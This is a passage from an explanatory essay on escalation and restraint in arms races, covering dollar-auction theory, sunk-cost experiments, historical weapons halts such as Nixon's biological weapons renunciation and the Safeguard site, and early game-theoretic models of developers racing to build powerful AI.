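The reasoning works backwards from the budget of $2.50, which nobody can top. A bidder at $1.55 would respond to a challenge by raising to $2.50, because paying another 95 cents would win the dollar. An opponent with a lower bid knows this, and would have to jump straight to $2.50 to win, at an extra cost of at least a dollar. A bid of $1.55 is therefore safe. By the same argument, a bidder at 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55, so 60 cents is safe too. The second player, who has bid nothing, would have to pay $1.55 to reach the next safe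 bid, which is more than the prize is worth, and so has no reason to bid.

For states, this would mean that a large enough first commitment ends the contest before any escalation. But the bidders must know the budgets exactly. With $2.40 each, the right opening bid falls to 50 cents, and few governments know a rival's limits that well. Leininger's *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations* (1989) found that escalation can arise when rational bidders choose partly at random. Gabrielle Demange showed in 1992 that if the players are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable outcome may involve escalation. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) argues that escalation can be rational if bids have no upper limit, since O'Neill's method then has no last bid to start from.

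Even so, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, analysed the auction in its original form and found no equilibrium in which rational bidders' expected payments exceed the value of the prize. If Shubik's figure of three to five dollars was typical, something other than rational bidding must explain the payments.

One possible explanation for bids above a dollar is spite. Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, consider bidders who care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit. If two such bidders have $2.50 each, one ends up paying $2.50 and the other $1.50, a total of $4 for a one-dollar prize. This fits the wish to punish that Teger observed. People may also simply enjoy winning, which *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* lists, along with a taste for risk, among the reasons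 for overbidding. Bids above a dollar are therefore poor evidence that bidders were trying to recover money they had already bid.

### Experiments on sunk costs

Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, studied whether people escalate when they have no rival. In 1976 he asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half of them chose which division would get the first $10 million, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told them how that division had done and asked them to divide another $20 million. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it turn out badly gave the same division about $13 million on average, more than any other group.

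The classic evidence that people escalate their investment to justify their own decisions comes from a study that has not held up well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study. In 2021, Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results in 2022.

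In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether having already spent money on a project makes people more willing to continue it. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane that conventional radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a radar-evading plane that was faster and much cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money to finish their own plane. A second group was told about the same rival plane, but their company had not started its own and had $1 million left for research. Only 10 of 60 would have spent that money on developing one.

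The first two groups could have answered differently because a plane that cost $1 million might sound inferior to one that cost about $11 million. Arkes and Blumer therefore asked a third group about starting a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But starting would now cost ten times as much as finishing, so neither comparison holds both the remaining cost and the quality of the plane constant. Still, it is hard to see why anyone should pay even $1 million for a plane that is worse than one already on sale, and the gap between 85% and 17% is very large.

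Spending also seemed to affect what the students believed. In a repeat of the experiment, students told that part of the budget had already been spent put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among those told that nothing had been spent. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or the decision to continue made them optimistic. In either case, a government's forecasts would be too favourable to a programme it had already paid for.

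Personal involvement mattered less than Staw's work suggested. When the story was about "Acme Airlines" and the students were only giving an opinion, 37 of 58 still wanted to finish the plane, while 2 of the 37 asked about starting it wanted to do so. In another question, about a third of students chose the ski trip they would enjoy less because they had paid more for it, and students who had studied sunk costs that semester were just as likely to choose it.

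The effect was smaller and shorter when people spent real money. Arkes and Blumer gave random discounts to people buying season tickets at a university theatre. Over the first five plays, those who paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with discounts used 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The basic finding has also done better than Staw's in replications. Nautilus' *The Mental Glitch That Makes Us Throw Good Money After Bad* reports that a large consortium of researchers reproduced it along with nine other psychological effects.

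Arkes and Blumer thought that people continue because stopping would mean admitting waste. They quoted two US senators who made this case in 1981 for finishing a canal. One said that ending a project after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". They also quoted a nuclear executive who planned to exploit the effect by having the industry start building plants before its opponents noticed. The executive expected that nobody would stop the industry once it had "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". This may have been right for a different reason, since finishing a half-built power station costs less than building a new one.

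Evidence from politicians is more relevant to weapons programmes than evidence from students and theatregoers. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) put a similar question to 382 serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 4,415 citizens. In the scenario, a government had invested $500 million in loans to small businesses and got back either $450 million or $300 million. Officials now wanted another $100 million, which they said would recover the whole shortfall and pay for itself. Among the politicians, 84% voted to extend the scheme, compared with 71% of the citizens.

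Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more prone than citizens to escalate when they face sunk costs, but their design shows only that the politicians were readier to continue. Officials forecast that the government would spend $100 million and get back $150 million or $300 million, so anyone who believed them should have voted yes. The politicians may simply have trusted that forecast more. Every version also included an earlier loss, so there was no comparison without one. *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* reports that 86% of politicians supported the extension after the small loss and 81% after the large one, a difference that could be due to chance.

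### When past spending is a good reason

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that rational people often have reason to take past spending into account, because it gives them information, affects their reputation, and limits the money and time they have left. These reasons don't depend on valuing the lost money for its own sake. For example, a company that has used most of its budget on one design may be unable to afford another, so finishing the first is its best remaining option. If a minister drops projects as soon as they run into trouble, contractors may no longer want to invest in the next one.

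People can also use past spending to make up for what they have forgotten. *Mnemonomics* presents a model in which a decision-maker has forgotten some of the reasons for starting a project, but can infer from a large investment that they must have been good. In an experiment based on the model, participants with unimpaired memory were less eager to finish a project when they had spent more on it. When the experimenters restricted what participants could remember, greater spending instead went with more eagerness to finish. Governments change staff and lose records, so their officials may make the same inference. It will mislead them if the original reason, such as a rival's programme, no longer exists.

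Spending can also influence the rival. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to show they are serious. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that would embarrass them at home if they backed down, or sink costs by doing something expensive, such as mobilizing troops. Suppose a determined state values the prize at 15, a half-hearted one values it at 8, and a display costing 9 would persuade the rival to give way. The determined state would gain 6 by making the display, while the half-hearted one would lose 1, so a rival who sees the display can conclude that the state is determined.

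In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A pure sunk-cost signal gives a state a reason to spend initially but not to continue, because the spending does not change its later choice between fighting and giving way.

Most military spending is not purely a sunk cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing troops costs money whatever happens but also makes victory likelier if war comes, so it does tie a leader's hands. Once he includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. A weapons laboratory also has both effects, and a rival who sees one being built may not know whether its owner is determined or bluffing.

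### Contracts and expectations

A government may also keep buying weapons to keep the firms that make them in work. James Kurth, an American political scientist, noticed in the early 1970s that large aerospace contracts tended to go to a company just as one of its production lines was running out of work. The new weapon was usually similar to the old one. Lockheed went from the Polaris submarine missile to Poseidon, for example, and Boeing from one version of the Minuteman missile to the next. Kurth called this the follow-on imperative. In his account, officials saw a large production line as a national resource and did not want it to close, and politicians were concerned about the jobs.

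The follow-on imperative differs from the sunk cost fallacy because it concerns what the country would lose in future. If an unneeded order costs 10, and reopening a closed line in an emergency would cost 30 more than keeping it open, the order is worth placing when the chance of an emergency is above one in three. But the company, its workers and the service that wants the weapon all have an incentive to exaggerate that chance.

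In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that missiles became steadily more accurate because particular organizations wanted accuracy and paid for it. He questioned the idea, which Edward Teller had applied to the hydrogen bomb, that a technology has a natural path that institutions can only follow. The belief that accuracy would keep improving was partly self-fulfilling, since designers who expected their competitors to improve had to try to keep up. Airlines used related navigation technology but wanted it cheap and reliable. Once it was accurate enough for them, they had little reason to pay for more accuracy.

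MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later argued that even the ability to make nuclear weapons could fade. Designing them takes skills and judgement that people learn from one another and cannot fully write down, so a long enough halt would erode the ability as designers retired. If they are right, a halt would have more lasting effects than Teller allowed, and officials would have reason to fear one because they could not quickly rebuild the lost capacity. MacKenzie's argument shows that a technical path can change, but not that one state can change it while a rival continues.

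### How to tell the explanations apart

All these theories can explain why a programme continues, so cases where circumstances change are more informative. The theories imply different responses to news that a rival is determined to go on. In Richardson's equations, a state builds more when its rival does. In the dollar auction, a bidder who learns that the other will almost certainly not quit should stop, because another ten cents would buy less than a one in ten chance of the dollar. A state that is reacting to its rival's arms should slow down when it learns that the rival is weaker than it thought. American missile building did not slow after the missile gap proved illusory, which suggests that Soviet missiles were not the only thing driving it.

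A change of leadership helps show whether self-justification keeps a programme going. A new minister inherits the same rival, factories and contractors but has no past decision to defend. If programmes often end soon after the people who started them leave, even though the programmes' prospects have not changed, that supports Staw's explanation despite the failed replication. If new ministers continue programmes as readily as old ones, self-justification is probably not the reason.

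When a plant loses its value, its owner has sunk costs but no useful installed capacity. If a new method makes an expensive factory useless, for example, the factory no longer gives its owner a good reason to continue, but officials may still want something to show for the money spent. Conversely, a government that captures a working factory or receives one as a gift has the capacity without having paid for it. If capacity is what matters, that government should be just as willing to use the factory as one that paid to build it.

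Reputation and signalling, unlike the other explanations, depend on people knowing about the spending. A government cannot show resolve by spending money that its rival does not know about, so the Manhattan Project's secret wartime budget cannot have been a signal to Germany or Japan. Concern for reputation at home should be strongest when the public is watching. Sheffer and colleagues told half of the politicians in their study that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. Of that group, 81% supported the extension, compared with 86% of the others, so there was no sign that publicity made them more reluctant to stop.

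The best evidence on the follow-on imperative is the timing of contracts. If Kurth was right, new contracts should follow the end of old ones, even in years with no alarming news about the rival, whereas if governments are responding to a threat, orders should follow the news, even when production lines are full. A single contract signed when a factory is idle and the enemy has a new missile fits either account, and officials who want to keep the factory open will naturally cite the missile to justify the contract.

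## Weapons programmes and research that were stopped, 1969–1992

Rivalry and past spending do not always keep a programme going. Between 1969 and 1976 the United States gave up its biological weapons and closed a missile defence site on which it had spent nearly $6 billion. During the same period, molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments for several months. But the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed a treaty banning such weapons, and this remains a strong example for people who distrust unverified halts.

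### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all methods of biological warfare and limit its research to defence. The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology.

The pressure for a change of policy was largely political. Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces it to efforts at the United Nations to outlaw chemical and biological weapons and to three incidents, all involving chemicals rather than germs: the use of tear gas in Vietnam, an accident at the Dugway testing ground in Utah, and the exposure of soldiers to nerve agent on Okinawa.

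In February 1969 the intelligence agencies reported recent signs that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons, but they had too little evidence to estimate the types or quantities.

At a National Security Council meeting on 18 November, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping the weapons. He said that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, and that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could begin production within 30 days but would take two to three years to reopen if the government closed it. He also said that it was hard to verify what an enemy had, and that being unable to respond would be a catastrophe. His arguments from existing capacity and uncertainty about the rival did not prevail on this occasion.

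The Joint Chiefs' case failed because most of the others at the meeting thought biological weapons would be of little use, even for retaliation. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to appear after an attack, that retaliation might take another two, and that nobody knew how the disease would spread. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured keeping only defensive research, and Wheeler conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

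Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, wanted to protect chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He complained that opponents of biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones too, and he proposed to separate the two and renounce only biological weapons. Nixon did so, and his formal order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. It also allowed research into offensive uses of biological agents where this was necessary to develop defences.

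Nixon gave up biological weapons without claiming to trust the Soviet Union. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he said that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who ignored such "rational restraints", and that the intelligence agencies would keep watching. He was too hopeful about the agencies, but his decision did not depend on them, because a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to lose by having no biological weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb.

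The government destroyed its stockpile in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Defensive research continued. During the military build-up of the 1980s, its annual budget, adjusted for inflation, grew larger than the offensive programme's had been in most years.

### Biopreparat

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in April 1972. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but not research, and it did not provide for on-site inspection. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the ban on research and the provision for on-site inspection were both deleted from the British draft. Nixon's advisers, however, had described that draft in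 1969 as lacking on-site verification and relying on the United Nations to investigate complaints.

By then the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, a decision Leitenberg dates to the end of 1971. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes as a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover. Biopreparat and the laboratories of three ministries made up a network of 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven plants were ready to make biological agents if war with the United States seemed near, and could have produced thousands of tons within a year.

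Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, tries to explain why Moscow expanded its programme just as Washington was ending its own. The Soviet documents on the decision are still secret, so he relies heavily on scientists from Biopreparat, who were not senior enough to have witnessed it. Most of them credited the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology had fallen behind and saw that the army could pay for it to catch up. He reportedly said that the party leadership would never fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

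Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry thought that the existing biological programme was achieving nothing and that the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their position. But General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, probably told them that the Americans had lied and had moved the work to universities and private companies. The American press had watched the weapons being destroyed, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured a former weapons laboratory that was about to become a cancer research centre, but the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. Such claims were hard to disprove because a visit to one former laboratory could not show that the work had stopped everywhere else. British reports of German inactivity had similarly failed to satisfy Groves in 1944.

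The United States also gave the Soviet Union false grounds for suspicion. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret American weapons programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by mid-year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. It may, however, have affected work on particular weapons. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the Americans were doing the same.

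It is therefore unclear which game the Soviet Union was playing. Scientists in the programme heard at KGB briefings that American work was continuing, and some may have sincerely wanted to keep up. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known it had stopped. A government that knows its rival has stopped and expands its own programme anyway is behaving as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. More American openness might have reassured the scientists but would have made no difference to leaders who already knew.

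The secret lasted until late October 1989, when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government up to fifteen times to close the programme. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted to it and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. The civilian sites opened after the United States and the European Union offered money to convert them to peaceful work.

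This history badly undermines any proposal to halt weapons research on trust, but it is weaker evidence that the United States was wrong to stop. Soviet bombers could not have carried the weapons to any part of the American mainland except Alaska, and the United States still had the nuclear deterrent that Nixon's advisers relied on. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe, so the harm from being wrong about Soviet compliance would have fallen mainly on other countries. Continuing the American programme would have made Smirnov's claims about the Americans true, and it might not have restrained the Soviet programme, which began in 1928, when no other country had one.

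### The Safeguard missile defence site

Safeguard was an American system for shooting down Soviet missiles before they reached American missile silos. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* (1969) record David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, saying in March of that year that there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead". Nixon went ahead, and in August the Senate approved the first phase only after the vice president broke a tie. Brookings' *Missile defense* puts the expected total cost, including operations, at $10.3 billion.

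The two superpowers had a reason to limit such defences together. If one side could stop most incoming missiles, the other might fear that its rival could strike first and survive the reply, and would build more missiles to be safe. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one. The United States abandoned a half-built site in Montana and finished the one in North Dakota. The Soviet Union kept its site near Moscow.

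Each side could check on the other without inspectors, because satellites can photograph the enormous radars that missile defence needs, which take years to build. In the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* on the arms talks, Nixon calls this ability to verify a "major new factor". When someone asks whether the Soviets could neutralize it, Richard Helms, the CIA director, answers, "Sure, very easily." The treaty dealt with this danger by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's means of observation.

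The North Dakota site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, the exact date planners had set four years earlier, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977). By then the government had spent nearly $6 billion on Safeguard, and the army had already decided to shut the site the following July. According to the army's history, the decisive vote in Congress came in February 1976 and stemmed from an earlier recommendation by the secretary of defence. The first interceptors had been ready since April 1975 and the site kept working until February 1976, contrary to a popular story that the system ran for a single day because of a vote in Congress on 2 October.

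A single site could not protect much, and closing it would save the cost of running it, so closure was the right choice for a government ignoring sunk costs. Past spending may still have delayed the closure, since the army opened the site on schedule when it already planned to close it nine months later. However, the army would also have learned something from running it for a while. The government removed the missiles but kept the long-range radar, which could still give early warning of an attack.

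Strong local interests did not save Safeguard. About 1,500 people in the nearby town of Langdon, roughly a third of the population, worked on the project. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *SAFEGUARD ABM Program in North Central Montana* (2025) describes how residents of four counties had prepared for an influx of federal money that could have changed the region for generations. The treaty remained in force for a quarter of a century after Safeguard ended, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

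### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy them inside bacteria. Concern about this work began with an experiment that combined the DNA of a monkey virus with genes from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Paul Berg recounts in an essay for the Nobel Prize website that the concern grew as the technique improved and researchers became able to copy DNA from almost any organism.

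Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, met a small group of colleagues in April 1974. In a letter published in *Science* that July, they asked scientists everywhere to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that the moratorium was "universally observed".

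The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to review the research and its hazards. They agreed on guidelines that let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The letter had named the conference as the next step, so researchers knew from the start that they were being asked for a limited delay. They were giving up very little money but possibly much scientific credit. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says that the technique promised to revolutionize molecular biology, although it had no practical application yet.

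No inspectors checked whether laboratories complied. The field was small, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could hardly have claimed credit for the results without publishing them, but this restrained only those who wanted to publish. The Soviet government had by then set up Biopreparat to make weapons with the same technique, and nobody outside could have known whether its laboratories were observing the moratorium. No evidence has emerged that they broke it, but the claim that it was "universally" observed can only describe scientists who worked in the open.

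### Conditions for a halt

Nixon's decision to keep American chemical weapons is a useful comparison, because he made it on the same day as his decision to give up biological weapons, with the same advisers and facing the same rival.

| Decision | Military value as judged at the time | Confidence in the rival | Ability to verify | Interests built up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, ended 1969 | Low, except to the Joint Chiefs | Low | Poor | Modest |
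| US chemical weapons, kept 1969 | High, as a deterrent | Low | Poor | Strong military support |
| Soviet biological weapons, expanded 1971 | Disputed, then high | Low | Poor | Strong, among scientists and officers |
| Safeguard, closed 1976 | Low once limited to one site | Moderate | Good | Strong, including a local economy |
| Recombinant DNA, paused 1974–75 | Little considered in the West | Not an issue | Informal | Mainly scientific careers |

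Military value is the explanation that best fits the American decisions. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones, though in both cases it had little confidence in the Soviet Union and no good way to check on it. At the time, American intelligence agencies estimated the Soviet chemical stockpile at about 275,000 tons, though they thought that figure might be too high. The United States also ended Safeguard despite the strong interests behind it, and the biological programme despite its low cost.

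Verification matters more when each side would lose a lot if the other cheated. The ABM Treaty limited a system that both sides took seriously, and each could see whether the other was complying. The Biological Weapons Convention included no comparable way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, violated it from the start. An AI agreement would also be hard to verify, because a computer program is easier to hide than a radar.

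These cases disprove the claim that rivalry and spending always prevent a halt, but they cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because a list of halts leaves out the programmes that nobody stopped. The American decisions are also not fully independent, since Nixon both ended the biological weapons programme and signed the ABM Treaty, in years when both superpowers wanted better relations. There are too few cases to separate the four conditions properly. Safeguard, for example, had both low value and good verification.

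### Whether states give up only weapons they do not want

A sceptic may object that states give up only weapons they do not want, so they gave up little in these halts, which are weak evidence that states would stop a programme they valued. The records partly support this. Laird told Nixon that biological weapons had no value as a deterrent, and Packard had seen no simple reason to build Safeguard. If this objection is right, these cases give little reason to hope for a halt to frontier AI research, because governments and companies want frontier AI very much.

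The objection that states give up only weapons they do not want is circular if the only evidence that a state did not want a weapon is that it gave the weapon up. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons, but they lost the argument. An agreement can also change what a state wants. The treaty that limited Safeguard to one site made the system less valuable and so helped cause the lack of interest that later closed it. In the Soviet Union, interest in biological weapons grew because officials who saw no use for them lost to a scientist and a general who had their own reasons for finding one.

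American chemical weapons are the hardest case for the sceptic. The Joint Chiefs insisted on keeping them in 1969, and in the 1980s President Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production. Mauroni notes that Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, cancelled the offensive programme in anticipation of a global treaty banning the weapons. They had probably lost some of their value as the Cold War ended, but the military had thought them worth having for decades.

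## The first mathematical models of an AI race, 2013–2022

Theorists began to model an AI race in the 2010s. They assumed the technology would be so powerful that whoever built it first would win nearly everything, whereas the American halts of 1969 to 1976 mostly concerned weapons that officials thought had limited use. The theorists wanted to know how much danger competitors would accept to finish first.

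### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute circulated the paper as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect this risk, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

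A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1, both know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety of 0.8, its score is 0.7. B can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.4, which would also be its expected result. Losing would give B an expected result of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If A chose a safety of 0.9, its score would drop to 0.6, and B could win with a safety of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.45 it would get by losing. A therefore goes no higher than 0.8, and the chance of a disaster is 20%.

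The leader's safety is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between the teams. If A's lead were 0.1 and the enmity 0.5, its safety would be 0.2 and the chance of a disaster 80%. If the lead were 0.4 and the enmity 1, the chance would be 60%. The more capable team wins in all these cases, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, so cutting safety raises the risk of disaster without changing who wins.

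### What the teams know about each other

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Since a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions, μ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. They then worked out what teams would do if they knew nobody's capability, only their own (x), or everyone's.

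| Teams know | Safety chosen | Threshold for μ | Risk of disaster below the threshold | Risk at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | en | 1 − μ/(en) | 0 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | en − e + 1 | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e, by the leader | e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

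The top row is the easiest to derive. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ of 1, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth s and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.01s. But it already had an even chance of winning, and if it wins, it now faces an extra risk of 0.01, so it loses 0.005 on average. The gain and the loss balance when s is 0.5. If μ is 2, the same cut raises the chance of winning by only half a point, and each team takes full precautions.

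The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first three rows, the risk rises or stays the same as the teams learn more. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, harm that comes from true knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, even a strong team takes risks if another is close behind.

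The last row shows the exception. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability. Such ignorance was plausible in 2013, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is less likely to be weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the same change raises the risk from 12% to 27%.

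Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between teams, and directing research towards methods where cutting corners gains little. They also suggest keeping capabilities secret when enmity is high, but admit that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

### Speed, setbacks and imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. Each developer works either safely, at a speed of 1 and at some cost, or unsafely, at a higher speed s. Developers earn a little from their products in every round, and the first to complete W rounds takes a large prize B, or shares it in a tie. A developer who always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Over time, developers copy those who do better and occasionally try a different strategy.

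When the prize is close and very large, the earnings along the way hardly matter. The table assumes that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. It shows what a developer can expect from the prize per round of work, on a scale where a safe developer with no competitor would get 1.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
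| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | Unsafe work |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | Unsafe work |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 | Unsafe work |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | Safe work |

Han and colleagues divide the outcomes into three zones. In the innovation zone, where p is below 1 − 1/s (33% here), developers earn more when all of them work unsafely, and unsafe work spreads. In the compliance zone, where p is above 1 − 1/(3s) (78%), all developers do better when everyone works safely, and safe work spreads. Private and common interest conflict only in the dilemma zone between the two, where all developers would do better if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway.

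The dilemma zone contains both games from the first section. At a risk of 60%, a developer does better by working unsafely even if its rival is certain to work safely (0.6 against 0.5), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, it does better by working safely if its rival does (0.5 against 0.45), so this is an assurance game, and reliable news that the rival is working safely would be enough to make it do the same. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a risk of 67%.

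Starting out cooperatively and then copying the other player's last move does not help in this race, though it can sustain cooperation in many repeated games. A developer who works safely in the first round has already fallen behind by the time it responds, and the rival wins the prize. With five developers instead of two, the dilemma zone stretches from 33% to 94%, because it takes only one unsafe developer to win the race.

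If the prize is very far off, the regular earnings matter more than speed, and the dilemma can be reversed, so that developers work safely even though they would all earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues therefore warn that regulating without knowing how close the prize is could do harm.

This advice depends on their defining the common interest as the developers' average earnings. By that standard, unsafe work is better for everyone at a 30% risk of losing everything. They also tried spreading the damage to competitors, which made no difference when the prize was close, because a safe developer who has lost the race has little left to lose. They did not include people outside the race. If a setback could also harm the public, the innovation zone would shrink and might disappear.

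### Rewards and penalties between developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, asked whether developers could get out of the dilemma by policing one another. In their model, some developers penalize an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Others reward a safe rival by speeding it up with knowledge or staff. Penalizing or rewarding a rival also slows the developer that does it.

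Penalties work over a wide range, even when they slow the developer who imposes them as much as the unsafe rival. A penalty strong enough to bring the rival to a standstill favours safety throughout the dilemma zone. If it slows both equally, the developer who imposes it stops too, and neither reaches the prize. But a penalty that slows the rival a lot and the developer who imposes it only a little also discourages unsafe work in the innovation zone, where that work would have raised everyone's earnings.

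Rewards avoid that problem but are usually weaker. They help only if they speed up the rival more than they slow the giver. In the example above, if a reward slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the rival by 3, rewarding developers tend to prevail over unsafe ones once the risk reaches 44%, rather than 78%. However, developers who accept help without giving any do better than those who give it, so the helpers stay rare. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

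The later paper *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* links the model's developers in a network instead of assuming that they all meet equally often. In nearly all cases, the race eased when a very small number of well-connected developers were made to work safely, so a regulator might not have to regulate every developer. This is more promising for companies in one country than for two rival states, which have no regulator above them.

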